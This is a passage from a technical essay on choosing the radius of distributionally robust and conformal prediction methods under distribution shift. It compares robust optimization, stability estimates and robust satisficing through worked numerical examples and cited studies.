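The radius of 0.046 expresses how much the threshold had to rise, on the scale of a divergence, and is not the distance to the worst slice. A population made up only of the oldest third has a chi-square divergence of 2 from the full data. A ball of radius 2 would require the 99.9% quantile, because its adversary can concentrate weight on far fewer than a third of the patients. Protecting every possible third requires only the 98.3% quantile, which leaves 50 misses among the 3,000 patients, so even the thousand with the largest errors have 95% coverage. The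 search considers only thirds that a ranking by features can pick out, and the errors in those are usually less extreme.

### The share δ in place of ρ

The user must choose δ before the procedure can calculate ρ. To see how much this choice matters, suppose the hospital's prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation that rises steadily from 1 day for the youngest patient to 2 days for the oldest, and that ages are spread evenly. The worst slice is then always the one with the oldest patients.

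| Smallest share δ | Resulting radius ρ | Extra width over the standard set |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.016 | 13% |
| 1/3 | 0.032 | 18% |
| 1/10 | 0.066 | 25% |

Lowering δ from a half to a tenth quadruples the radius. The paper gives no rule for choosing the value, and its simulation uses one third without explanation. The user also has to decide what shapes of slice to search, how to draw the directions, and how many of them may fail. So the user still makes an arbitrary choice, but of δ and these other settings instead of ρ.

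The move is still useful, because a hospital manager may well have a view on whether the sets should work for any group that makes up a tenth of the patients, but probably has none on whether ρ should be 0.03 or 0.07. The change in ρ also has less effect than its size suggests, since the widest sets in the table are only about 11% wider than the narrowest robust ones.

The size of the dataset limits how small δ can be. With 3,000 patients and δ = 1/3, a slice holds at least 1,000 patients, and the standard error of its coverage is about 0.7 percentage points. With δ = 0.01, a slice may hold only 30 patients, of whom one or two should be misses, and a search over thousands of directions will find slices with four or five misses by chance. This is why the error bound of Cauchois and colleagues grows like 1/√(δn). Small groups are often the ones a user worries about, but this method can't measure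 the radius needed for them unless the dataset is very large.

### What happened in the tests

The main tests used photographs. Recht and colleagues had built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by carefully repeating the original collection procedure, and had found that published classifiers were clearly less accurate on them. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on part of the original data and calibrated prediction sets on the rest. The standard sets contained the right label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the images in ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set, against a target of 90%.

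The coverage formula gives the smallest shift that could account for each of these failures. A fall from 95% to 88% requires a chi-square divergence of at least 0.07²/(0.95 × 0.05), or 0.10, between the old and new scores. The ImageNet result requires at least 0.11. For these classifiers at least, the shift was therefore 0.1 or more even when the procedure was repeated as faithfully as possible.

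The robust sets had higher coverage than the standard ones on both datasets and were not much larger. Three ways of choosing the direction gave similar results. Cauchois and colleagues find this notable, since they built their slices for a kind of shift that re-collecting photographs is unlikely to produce, but that mismatch also makes the result harder to interpret. Each prediction set depends only on its threshold, so raising the threshold by the same amount for any other reason would have produced exactly the same sets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that standard sets are too narrow, but weaker evidence that slicing the old data measured the shift to the new data.

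In another experiment, they took nine regression datasets and reweighted the test data along the direction in which the features varied most. They fixed ρ at 0.01, roughly the median divergence of the shifts they had created. A user facing an unknown shift could not choose ρ this way. Average coverage was consistently above the 95% target on five of the datasets, although their typical shifts were larger than the radius, with divergences of 0.02 to 0.05 on four and 3.65 on the fifth.

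A ball of radius 0.01 can protect against a shift of 3.65 because the guarantee is for the worst shift of a given size, and most shifts are less harmful. The same distance in the features can also do a lot of harm to one model and none to another, as an extreme simulation in the same paper shows. Cauchois and colleagues moved the mean of one feature by two standard deviations, which is a chi-square divergence of about 54 between the old and new inputs. When the model was correct, its errors had the same distribution as before and the standard sets still worked. When the model was wrong, the coverage of the standard sets fell sharply, while the robust sets held up over a fairly wide range of errors in the model.

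### Later versions of the ball

Later papers have improved the ball more than the measurement of its radius. To allow for outcomes that chi-square and KL balls leave out, such as images from a new kind of camera, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a ball that has two radii. Every example may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of them may change into anything. For scores, the worst-case 95% quantile has a simple form:

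worst-case quantile = (95% + ρ) quantile of the old scores + ε.

With ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the user takes the 97% quantile and adds 0.1. If the ball describes shifts in the inputs and labels, the user must first multiply ε by the steepest slope of the score. Both radii have a plain meaning, so they are easier to discuss with someone who knows the application. A camera engineer may know how much a new sensor changes pixel values, and a clinic's staff may know what share of its records come from a new machine.

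The formula is also sensitive to small errors in ρ. At ρ = 0.04 the user needs the 99% quantile, and at 0.05 no finite threshold is safe, because the adversary may make one example in twenty arbitrarily bad. The same happens with a total-variation ball, for which *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the rule that a radius of r lowers coverage by at most r. A chi-square radius twice as large as necessary widens the sets somewhat, but an error of 0.02 or 0.03 in the radius of these balls can make the sets useless.

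Applied work often doesn't measure the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) builds on the method of Cauchois and colleagues to predict, while a system is running, whether it will meet its specification. The paper assumes that the shift is no larger than a given bound, which is reasonable for a theorem, but an engineer still has to determine how large a shift to expect.

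### Differences between sites

Someone with data from many places can measure how much the data distribution differs between them, instead of guessing at shifts by slicing one dataset. Replication projects in the social sciences are close to ideal for this, because many teams run the same study on different people.

In *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler analyse 680 such studies, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. One method they examine applies this view literally, setting the radius to the 99% quantile of the KL divergences measured between sites and reporting the worst case over the ball. The resulting intervals contained the true effects but were far too wide to be useful.

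The worst-case assumption was probably more at fault than the measurement. Suppose a population consists of 100 equally common groups, and moving to another site makes each group more or less common by about 20%, at random. The chi-square divergence is 0.2², or 0.04. An adversary with this radius would make all the high-loss groups more common and all the low-loss groups less common, raising the average loss by 0.2 standard deviations. Random changes mostly cancel, so the average loss moves by only about 0.02 standard deviations, as often down as up. With m groups, a random shift typically has 1/√m of the effect of the worst shift at the same distance. Even a perfectly measured radius will therefore give very cautious answers if the shift is not adversarial.

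Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, build a method on this idea. They assume that errors in data collection make some events slightly too common in the data and others slightly too rare, at random and with no favoured direction. Under this symmetry, the variance of every average is larger than sampling alone would make it, by the same factor:

variance of an average = s² × V/n.

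Here V is the ordinary variance of the quantity, and the factor s (δ in the paper) is 1 if there is no shift. Because s is the same for all averages, the user can estimate it from quantities that should agree but don't.

For example, an economist might estimate the effect of a training programme with five regressions, each with different control variables. Suppose the five estimates are uncorrelated and each has an ordinary standard error of 0.10, but the standard deviation among them is 0.25. Then s is about 2.5. The 95% interval around their average is ±0.31, compared with ±0.09 if the economist allowed only for sampling error and took s to be 1. (Part of the extra width comes from having only five estimates to work with.)

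This connects to the radius of 3.84/n, at which a chi-square ball gives a 95% interval for one average. Multiplying the variance by s² multiplies that radius by s² too. For a random shift of fixed size, Jeong and Rothenhäusler's formula gives s² = 1 + cn for some constant c, so the radius becomes

ρ = 3.84 × (1/n + c).

Only the first term disappears as data accumulate. Their proofs cover only shifts about as large as the sampling error, though they expect the method to be useful for larger shifts too.

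The weak point is the assumption that the five regressions would agree if the data were unlimited and undistorted. If one regression omits an important control variable, its estimate will differ from the others for reasons unrelated to shift, and s will be too large, though this at least makes the interval wider rather than narrower. Running five nearly identical regressions doesn't help, because they share the same biases, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler warn that their method becomes unstable in that case.

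### Several sources and one target

With several source populations, the user must also choose the centre of the ball. In *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to the sources, instead of the pooled data. If one hospital's measurements are centred on 0 and another's on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled data have two peaks and almost nothing in between. The barycentre has a single peak at 5, also with a standard deviation of 1. Each hospital is at distance 5 from this centre, which suggests how large a radius a third hospital might need.

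Peng and colleagues learn the radius from training examples instead of setting it from such distances. They infer which parts of a network, such as the brain, are connected when the target site has few scans and other sites have many. This requires choosing four sets of settings, including the radius and the weight of each source. They consider that cross-validation over all four would take too much computation and that concentration bounds are too conservative. They therefore turn the solver into a layered network and train it on examples where the right graph is known, so that it learns the settings together. The method recovered graphs more accurately than seven alternatives in simulations, and did better on a downstream diagnostic task with brain scans from the multi-site ABIDE I project. The gains were largest when the target site had few samples. Because a radius learned this way depends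 on the task and the other three sets of settings, it is closer to a tuned value than to a measurement.

If the radius is taken directly from distances between sites, 95% confidence requires at least 19 exchangeable sites, as it does for Guo's conformally calibrated Wasserstein radii. The replication projects have enough, with 65 sites, but few companies or hospital networks have close to that many.

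### Data from the target without labels

The user can often see inputs from the new population before learning the right answers. A hospital knows its new patients' ages and test results long before it knows their outcomes, and a chatbot's operator can compare this month's prompts with last month's without grading any replies.

Researchers usually use such data to reweight the old examples so that their inputs match the new ones. This corrects for a change in who the patients are, but assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same outcomes in both places. That assumption was often wrong in the replication data, where a sizeable difference between sites remained even after adjustment for recorded features.

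Jin and colleagues found that, on a standardized scale, the change in outcomes among people with the same features was usually no larger than the change in the features. The random-shift model gives a reason to expect this. If a shift has no favoured direction, it disturbs every standardized quantity by a similar amount, so the user can measure the change in the features and use it to estimate the change in outcomes they can't observe. Intervals built this way were reliable and much narrower than those from the KL ball.

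This is the best evidence for the measuring view, because it predicts a shift nobody has observed yet and the prediction can be checked. Jin and colleagues limit the claim to shifts like those between replications, where nobody is trying to defeat the model. In fraud detection, criminals could change how the features relate to fraud while the features themselves stayed almost the same, and a bound based on the features would then be far too small.

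### Measuring a distance in many dimensions

When there are many features, it is difficult to measure how large a past shift was, even with plenty of data from before and after it. The reason is the same as for the large radius that a Wasserstein ball needs to contain the true distribution. Two samples of a million points each from the 20-dimensional unit cube are at least 0.57 apart even when there is no shift. Subtracting this baseline doesn't give the size of the shift, because if the second population had moved by 0.1, the measured distance would rise by only about 0.01.

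The problem is worse with a KL or chi-square divergence, because two samples of continuous data share no points and the divergence computed directly between them is infinite. The user first has to estimate the likelihood ratio with a model, which Cauchois and colleagues think is probably impossible in high dimensions.

Some distances are much easier to estimate in high dimension. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use one called the maximum mean discrepancy. It is the largest difference, over a family of smooth functions, between a function's averages under the two distributions. But it limits the change in expected loss only if the loss is a multiple of a function in the family, and it can be small for two very different distributions if no function in the family has very different averages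 under them.

Measuring the shift in the scores, as in the calculation for CIFAR-10, avoids the problem, because a score is a single number. The distance between the score distributions is the one that matters for coverage, and it can't exceed the distance between the full distributions. But measuring it requires labels from the new population, and the result applies only to the model that produced the scores. If the user retrains that model by DRO with the measured radius, the scores change and the measurement no longer applies. The method is therefore a good way to choose a radius for validating a finished model, but not for training one.

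### Whether the next shift resembles the last

Past shifts, even when recorded exactly, help predict the next one only if the same kind of process produces both. Replications differ because different people take part at each laboratory, and the next laboratory will have different participants too. Hospitals in one network differ in their patients and equipment, so the past differences between them are a fair guide to the shift at a new hospital that buys the same equipment, but a poor guide to the shift at a hospital abroad.

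*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a case at a large American online retailer. Researchers built a model to predict which customers would leave, and the company used it to decide whom to try to keep. Some months later, once it knew who had left, the company found that the model did much worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign. The campaign had changed the mix of customers, among other things. A radius based on the differences between earlier groups of customers would have reflected ordinary month-to-month variation but not the effect of a campaign.

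The company could have seen the change in its customer mix from unlabeled inputs as soon as the new customers arrived, months before it knew who had left. It also knew the campaign was coming, so it could have run the campaign in one region first and measured the shift there before relying on the model everywhere else.

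## The view that one should fix the acceptable loss instead of the radius

Before its campaign, the retailer could probably have said how many wrong predictions it could tolerate, but not how large a divergence the campaign would cause. Most users are in this position. A hospital manager may know that an error rate above 10% is unacceptable, and a firm usually knows its budget.

Some researchers therefore ask the user to set an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The method then finds either the smallest distribution shift that would raise a given model's loss above that level or the decision whose loss exceeds it most slowly as the shift grows.

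### Stability

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, work with a fixed model or policy. Let R be its loss, P the distribution of the data, and y a limit above the current mean loss. The stability of the model is

I_y = min over Q of KL(Q, P), subject to E_Q[R] ≥ y.

This looks like a search over all distributions, but it reduces to a search over a single number λ. Let Q_λ be the distribution that multiplies the weight of each outcome by e^(λR) and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The rescaling divides by M(λ) = E_P[e^(λR)]. For any Q that reaches the limit and any λ ≥ 0,

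KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, Q_λ) + λE_Q[R] − log M(λ) ≥ λy − log M(λ),

because a KL divergence is never negative and E_Q[R] is at least y. The two sides are equal when Q is Q_λ and λ makes the mean loss exactly y. Hence

I_y = max over λ ≥ 0 of {λy − log E_P[e^(λR)]}.

To estimate stability from data, Namkoong and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over the observed losses.

For the classifier with 5% error, M(λ) is 0.95 + 0.05e^λ. With a limit of 10%, the best λ is 0.75 and the stability is 0.021. The smallest shift that reaches the limit doubles the weight of every mistake and multiplies the weight of every correct answer by 0.95.

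| Acceptable error | Stability (KL) |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.021 |
| 20% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.83 |

The table also gives the worst-case error for each radius it lists. For example, the worst-case error over a KL ball of radius 0.021 is 10%. A curve of worst-case loss against radius therefore contains all the stability figures.

Fixing a limit on the loss, like fixing a radius, can settle a choice between models. Models A and B from the earlier example have mean losses of 0.30 and 0.33 and standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.20. In the small-shift approximation, the chi-square divergence needed to raise a model's mean loss to a limit y is (y − mean)²/variance. At a limit of 0.34, this is 0.0064 for A and 0.0025 for B, so A is more stable. At 0.36, it is 0.014 for A and 0.023 for B, so B is more stable. The models tie at a limit of 0.35, where both divergences equal 0.01, the radius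 at which DRO switched from A to B. A user can more easily judge whether a loss of 0.35 is tolerable than judge a divergence of 0.01.

### Why stability against a large loss is hard to estimate

If the loss is bounded, the standard error of the stability estimate shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test examples. With 1,000 test examples, the classifier's estimated stability of 0.021 has a standard error of about 0.007, and four times as many examples would halve that error.

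Costs such as waiting times or insurance claims may have no upper limit. Namkoong and colleagues study costs whose tails fall off like e^(−σR), as those of a gamma distribution with shape α and mean α/σ do. For α between ½ and 1, they prove that even the best estimator has a worst-case error over this class of order

n^(−min(1/2, α/(σy))),

up to logarithmic factors. For the gamma distribution itself, α/(σy) is the mean cost divided by the limit. If the limit is no more than twice the mean, halving the error takes four times as much data. It takes 32 times as much for a limit of five times the mean, and about a thousand times as much for a limit of ten times the mean.

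The slowdown happens because the estimator averages e^(λR), and λ grows with the limit. Once λ exceeds σ/2, this quantity has infinite variance, so the average depends on a few very large costs that the sample may not include. A better estimator would not help. Namkoong and colleagues construct two distributions that have the same shape up to some high cost and differ beyond it. Their stabilities differ, but one can rarely tell from a sample of size n which of the two produced it. If σ is also unknown, the error can shrink no faster than 1/log n, so going from a thousand observations to a million at best halves it.

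A small sample can also make a system look perfectly safe. Suppose costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the limit is 10. The true stability is 10 − 1 − log 10, about 6.7. But in about 96% of samples of 1,000, no cost exceeds 10, so no reweighting of the sample can have a mean of 10 and the estimated stability is infinite.

### A test on health survey data

Namkoong and colleagues imagined an analyst in 2015 using the US National Health Interview Survey to predict which low-income people had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They trained three models on 396 features and set the acceptable error at 44%, about three times the lowest test error. They allowed shifts only in ten core variables, such as employment, education and health status.

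| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

On later survey data, which ran to 2018, the boosted trees did substantially worse, while the other two models held up. The trees had relied too much on the number of home visits by healthcare professionals, which changed a lot over the period. Stability had thus identified the fragile model from 2015 data alone, when the test errors gave no reason to suspect it. It was less informative about the other two models, because logistic regression scored well above the random forest but they did about equally well on the later data.

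This result depended on restricting the shift to ten variables. If people could be reweighted in any way, the formula for a classifier would give all three models a stability of 0.23 or 0.24, in the same order as their test errors. With the restriction, the loss becomes each person's expected error given the ten variables, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and can vary more for one model than for another. Namkoong and colleagues had to estimate this expected error with an additional model. So the user still had to know which variables might change, even though they did not have to guess the size of the shift.

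Another experiment compared rules for scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning had an average cost of 1,869, compared with 1,904 for a simple priority rule. When the acceptable cost was set at about twice the learned policy's cost, the priority rule had a slightly higher stability score, 0.236 against 0.225. It also held up better under five simulated changes to the arrival and service rates.

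### Shifts that reverse a finding

Namkoong and colleagues describe the s-value, which Gupta and Rothenhäusler introduced in 2021, as a similar notion of stability for statistical inference. It measures how small a shift could bring an estimated effect to zero, where its sign reverses.

Suppose the test scores of 10,000 pupils rise by 2 points on average, and the changes are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 0.1, so the average is 20 standard errors above zero. But a distribution with an average change of zero lies at a KL divergence of only 2²/(2 × 10²), or 0.02, from this one. A larger study would reduce the standard error but not the divergence. The rise is almost certainly real for the population the pupils came from, but a moderately different population might show none.

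Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to sensitivity analysis in the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Researchers found the link credible because a hidden cause, such as a hormone, would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain it away. That argument required both a calculation of how strong the hidden cause had to be and a judgment that no such cause was likely to exist, while stability and the s-value provide only the calculation.

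### Robust satisficing

Stability evaluates a model that already exists. Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed, uses an acceptable loss to choose the model or decision. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, extend it to a wider class of problems. With a target τ and the type-1 Wasserstein distance W, the problem is

min over θ and k ≥ 0 of k, subject to E_Q[ℓ(θ, X)] ≤ τ + k·W(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q.

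The smallest possible k is called the fragility. If a firm sets a target cost of $100 and finds a decision with a fragility of 4, a shift of distance 5 can raise the expected cost to at most $120. The distribution would have to move by at least 12.5 for the expected cost to reach $150. At distance zero, the constraint requires the average loss on the training data to be at most τ. Long, Sim and Zhou suggest setting τ some percentage above the lowest average training loss that any decision achieves.

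The constraint covers infinitely many distributions, but Ramachandra and colleagues show that it is equivalent to

(1/n) Σᵢ max over x of [ℓ(θ, x) − k‖x − xᵢ‖] ≤ τ.

The adversary can move each example anywhere, but its objective falls by k per unit of distance. In logistic regression with movable inputs and fixed labels, moving an example can increase this objective without limit unless k is at least ‖θ‖. Robust satisficing therefore minimizes ‖θ‖ while keeping the training loss within the target, and DRO minimizes the training loss plus ε‖θ‖. These are the standard constrained and penalized forms of the same regularization. Li, Xu and Zhan derive the radius that matches a given target for linear models with losses of this kind in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024).

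The guarantee applies to every distribution, not just those in the ball as in DRO, but this is a limited advantage. If no loss is steeper than L, every model satisfies the same kind of bound with k = L and its own training loss as τ. Satisficing lowers the slope k but raises the training loss. The bound also becomes weak far from the data, and computing it requires knowing how far away the relevant distribution is. Ramachandra and colleagues use the Fournier–Guillin bound for the distance between the data and the distribution that produced them, which reintroduces the dimension problem.

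### DRO against satisficing when something is known about the shift

In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (August 2026), Li, Mao and colleagues compared the two methods on the expected loss after the shift, which is the loss that matters to the user. They assume bounded data and a bounded loss with slope at most L, and for each method they bound how far this loss exceeds the best achievable one. All the bounds include the difference between the best achievable losses before and after the shift, plus a sampling error of order 1/√n rather than n^(−1/d). The remaining terms depend on the method, and W is the distance between the training and deployment distributions.

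| Method | Effect of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L·W | 0 |
| DRO with radius ε | L·max(W − ε, 0) | Extra worst-case loss from radius ε |
| Satisficing with target τ | k·W | τ minus the lowest training loss |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) guards against distributions within a chosen radius of the training data, while satisficing sets an acceptable loss and minimizes how much the loss can exceed it per unit of distance from the data. A small example from the literature shows the difference. The loss is |1 − xz|, the user picks x between 0 and 1, and z equals 1 in all the training data. Ordinary training picks x = 1, and so does DRO at any radius below 1. Satisficing with a target of 0.6 picks x = 0.4. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0 under DRO and 0.6 under satisficing. If z moves to 3, the loss is 2 under DRO and 0.2 under satisficing.

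Which method has the better bound depends on what the user knows. If the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO can use that size as its radius, which removes the effect of the shift from its bound. For satisficing, Li and colleagues set the target to the worst loss that the ordinary decision could suffer within that distance. The extra loss accepted for robustness is then about the same for both methods in large samples, but the satisficing bound still includes the term k·W, so DRO has the better bound. This result also requires that the expected training loss rise at least quadratically away from its minimum.

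They simulated a newsvendor with two products, where unmet demand costs 3 and 5 per unit and leftover stock costs 1. Over 500 random directions of shift, DRO had lower losses overall than satisficing at every shift size they reported. Satisficing also did worse overall than ordinary training, and the gap was wider for larger shifts.

The order can change if the user knows the direction but has to guess the size. DRO then uses the guessed distance as its radius, and satisficing uses the ordinary decision's loss at the guessed distribution as its target. The price of robustness is no higher for satisficing, apart from sampling error, because its target reflects one direction and the DRO ball protects against all of them. Satisficing also has the smaller shift term if kW ≤ L(W − ε), that is, if

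guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L.

If the fragility is 40% of L, for example, satisficing has the better bound when the guessed radius is at most 60% of the true distance. When the guessed radius is at least the true distance, DRO's shift term is zero but its price of robustness is higher, and the theory does not establish which method is better.

Li and colleagues tested this on an inventory problem with ten stores. Average demand was 20 per store, and emergency orders cost 30 per unit. Demand then rose by a total distance of 4, or about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly. When the guessed radius was far too small, satisficing had a lower total cost than DRO. When it was too large, the result depended on the price of ordinary stock. At a price of 5, DRO ordered far too much and did much worse than both satisficing and ordinary training. At a price of 20, DRO could do better than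 satisficing.

These results partly reflect the rules used to set τ and ε. For the inventory problem, Li and colleagues also calculated the target that would give the same orders as each radius. At a price of 5, their rule mostly set a target below the matching one, so satisficing was less cautious than DRO. At a price of 20, it mostly set a higher target, so satisficing was more cautious. The two methods differed in caution even though they used the same guess about demand. The theoretical comparison is between upper bounds, and the method with the lower bound does not necessarily have the lower loss.

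### Satisficing around a forecast

In September 2026, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, applied satisficing to decisions based on a single forecast, such as tomorrow's demand for groceries. The forecast d̂ can come from any model. A conformal score s(d, d̂) measures how far the actual outcome d is from it. Conformal robust satisficing finds the decision x with the smallest k for which

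cost(x, d) ≤ τ + k·s(d, d̂) for every possible outcome d.

The distances here are between outcomes, not distributions, so held-out forecast errors can be used to estimate their typical size. Suppose a warehouse has a target cost of $10,000 a day and a fragility of $20 per unit of forecast error, and the conformal threshold for 95% of errors is 100 units. The cost will then be at most $12,000 with probability at least 95%, as long as the new day is exchangeable with the held-out ones. A second result bounds the probability of exceeding the target by more than any chosen amount. The bound is the share of held-out cases in which the fragility times the forecast error is larger than that amount, plus an allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 independent held-out cases and 95% confidence, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points.

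Zhao and colleagues compared the conformal version of robust satisficing with the ordinary one on a knapsack problem, in which the user spends a budget on items of uncertain value. They used 40 historical samples and 1,000 test cases, with targets from 50% to 95% of the value achievable with perfect information. As the targets became stricter, ordinary satisficing failed more often to find a decision that met them, while the conformal version still found one in most cases. This is mainly because the conformal version starts from a forecast for the case at hand rather than the average of past cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a good forecast than for replacing the radius with a target.

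### Two ways to reach the same decisions

For many problems, choosing a target amounts to choosing a radius. By duality, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε is

min over k ≥ 0 of {kε + (1/n) Σᵢ max over x of [ℓ(θ, x) − k‖x − xᵢ‖]}.

Call the second term τ. DRO then minimizes τ + kε under the same constraint that satisficing uses. For each τ, the best k is the fragility k_τ, so the lowest worst-case loss is

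min over τ of (τ + ε·k_τ).

Every DRO decision that attains this minimum is therefore a satisficing decision for some target. Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for conformal scores and add the converse for convex problems, where a target τ matches the radius −1/k′_τ and k′_τ is the slope of the fragility k_τ at that target. They also show that a small increase in the radius raises the worst-case loss by k_τ times that increase. Li and colleagues (2026) credit Wang and colleagues (2025) with showing that Wasserstein DRO and satisficing share the same solutions when the objective is convex.

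One of their examples applies to the firm discussed earlier, whose profit at scale x was x − x²/2. Let the price be d, with a forecast of 1, so that profit is dx − x²/2. If the firm guards against a price error of up to r, it maximizes (1 − r)x − x²/2 and chooses x = 1 − r. If it sets a profit target instead, its fragility is x, because each unit of price error reduces profit by x. It therefore picks the smallest scale that meets the target at the forecast price.

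| Profit the firm is willing to give up | Scale | Price error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 4% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 50% |

A manager who agrees to give up 4% of profit has chosen a radius of 20%, probably without realizing it. If price errors of 20% never happen, the firm is giving up that profit for nothing, and the manager cannot tell this from the 4% target alone.

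The match between targets and radii is not always one to one. In the example with the loss |1 − xz|, DRO picks x = 1 at any radius below 1 and x = 0 at any radius above 1. At a radius of exactly 1, every x from 0 to 1 ties. Targets between 0 and 1 select each value of x in between, which the radius alone cannot do. In the knapsack problem, by contrast, a single decision is often best for a range of targets. If the problem is not convex, as with neural networks, some targets may have no matching radius. The match can also fail if several constraints are uncertain at once.

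The target loss may be easier to set than the radius, even where both approaches give the same solutions. In a simulated regression, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the best radius, 0.215, and the best target, 1.285 times the lowest training loss, gave comparable errors. When they varied each number by up to 15%, the mean squared error rose as high as 0.30 for the radius but only 0.125 for the target. The shift in this experiment reduced both true coefficients by 10%, which suits methods that shrink coefficients, so the result may not carry over to other shifts.

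### Where the target comes from

Fixing the acceptable loss works best when someone else has already set the limit. If a regulator allows an error rate of 10%, or a contract sets a maximum cost, the user can rank models by stability at that limit without guessing the size of the shift.

Many limits in the research have no such origin. Namkoong and colleagues used about three times the lowest test error for the health survey and about twice the lowest average cost for the queue. The survey limit was therefore a 44% error, which no one would call acceptable when predicting visits to a doctor. They also checked limits from 28% to 50%, and the boosted trees were the least stable model throughout. In supervised learning, Ramachandra and colleagues report that Sim and co-authors chose the target by cross-validation, and that satisficing generally did better than robust optimization tuned in the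 same way. But a target chosen by cross-validation no longer represents what the user can accept.

Even with a well-founded limit, we can use stability to rank systems but not to establish that any of them is safe enough. The classifier's stability of 0.021 is reassuring only if shifts of that size are rare or seldom harmful in direction. For comparison, coverage fell from 95% to 88% on the carefully rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. A fall that large requires a KL divergence of at least 0.038 between the old and new scores, almost twice the classifier's stability.

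## Whether a ball around the training data contains the shifts that occur

Comparing a classifier's stability with the size of a past shift makes sense only if shifts of the same size do similar harm. All the views that use a ball make some version of this assumption. They disagree about how large the set should be, but they all assume its shape. A ball includes distributions based on distance alone, so it may contain many shifts that will never happen and still exclude the one that does.

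### Same distance, different harm

In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) simulate a clinic where half the patients have a disease. Doctors order a lab test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, and a model then predicts who is sick. It classifies every untested patient as healthy, because most of them are. For tested patients, it uses both the lab result and the fact that a doctor ordered the test. The lab result is only moderately informative, so the model depends heavily on the doctors' decisions. Its accuracy is 75%.

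Suppose the testing policy changes, and each of the two testing rates rises or falls by 20 percentage points. All four possible shifts have a chi-square divergence of 0.20 from the original data.

| Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73% (original) | 27% (original) | 75% |
| 93% | 7% | 91% |
| 93% | 47% | 77% |
| 53% | 7% | 72% |
| 53% | 47% | 59% |

Shifts at the same distance from the training data can lower the error rate from 25% to 9% or raise it to 41%. The divergence measures how much more or less common each kind of case has become, but not how well the model does on those cases. On its own, a divergence of 0.20 implies only that accuracy will be between 55%, the worst case over the ball, and 94%. A manager who knew that doctors were about to test more patients of every kind could rule out most of that range without knowing the divergence.

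### Changes that no radius covers

All four policies only change how common the existing cases are, which is the only kind of change a KL or chi-square ball can contain. If even one case in a million is of a new kind, the divergence is infinite, so a larger radius doesn't help.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a retailer whose churn model failed after a marketing campaign. No offer before the campaign had been worth more than a 20% discount, but the campaign offered "buy one, get two free", or 67% off. The training data contained no customers with such a discount, so every KL or chi-square ball around it excludes a population with even a few of them.

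The retailer could have sorted discounts into coarse categories, such as "under 10%" and "10% or more". The new customers would then fall into an existing category, making the divergence finite. But this treats a 67% discount the same as a 20% one, which is what went wrong. Before the campaign, customers with large email discounts were more likely than others to leave, and afterwards they were less likely to. The chance that the company's neural network would rank a customer who left above one who stayed fell from 73% to 68%.

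A Wasserstein ball can include the new discounts, but someone has to choose how to measure the distance between two customers. For example, they have to decide whether going from a 20% discount to a 67% one is a larger change than switching from email to a phone app. They can't work this out from the old data, because no customer in it had a 67% discount.

For images, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which can rate a harmless change as larger than a harmful one. As an extreme case, take a scan of 100 by 100 pixels with one-pixel-wide stripes of black (0) and white (1). Moving the scan sideways by one pixel flips all 10,000 pixels, a distance of 100. Painting over a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels is a distance of at most 5. A ball large enough to allow the movement therefore also lets the adversary erase the lesion from every scan, using at most 5% of the radius.

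The user also has to set the transport cost of changing a label. In many applications this cost is infinite, including the logistic regression where Wasserstein DRO becomes norm regularization, so every distribution in the ball has the same share of each label as the training data. If 13% of the training patients have diabetes, then 13% of patients have it in every distribution the adversary can choose, however large ε is.

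### When DRO gives the same classifier as ordinary training

Even if a ball contains the shifts that occur, training against it may not change any of the classifier's predictions. We saw that the classifier with the fewest mistakes also has the lowest worst-case error over a chi-square ball, until that error reaches 100%. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for f-divergence balls in general.

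That leaves some hope for DRO, because people don't train classifiers by counting mistakes. They use a smooth loss such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, and the choice of radius can affect which model has the lowest worst-case value of that loss. Hu and colleagues show that this often makes no difference to the answers either. Their theorem assumes that

- the model can represent any function of the inputs,
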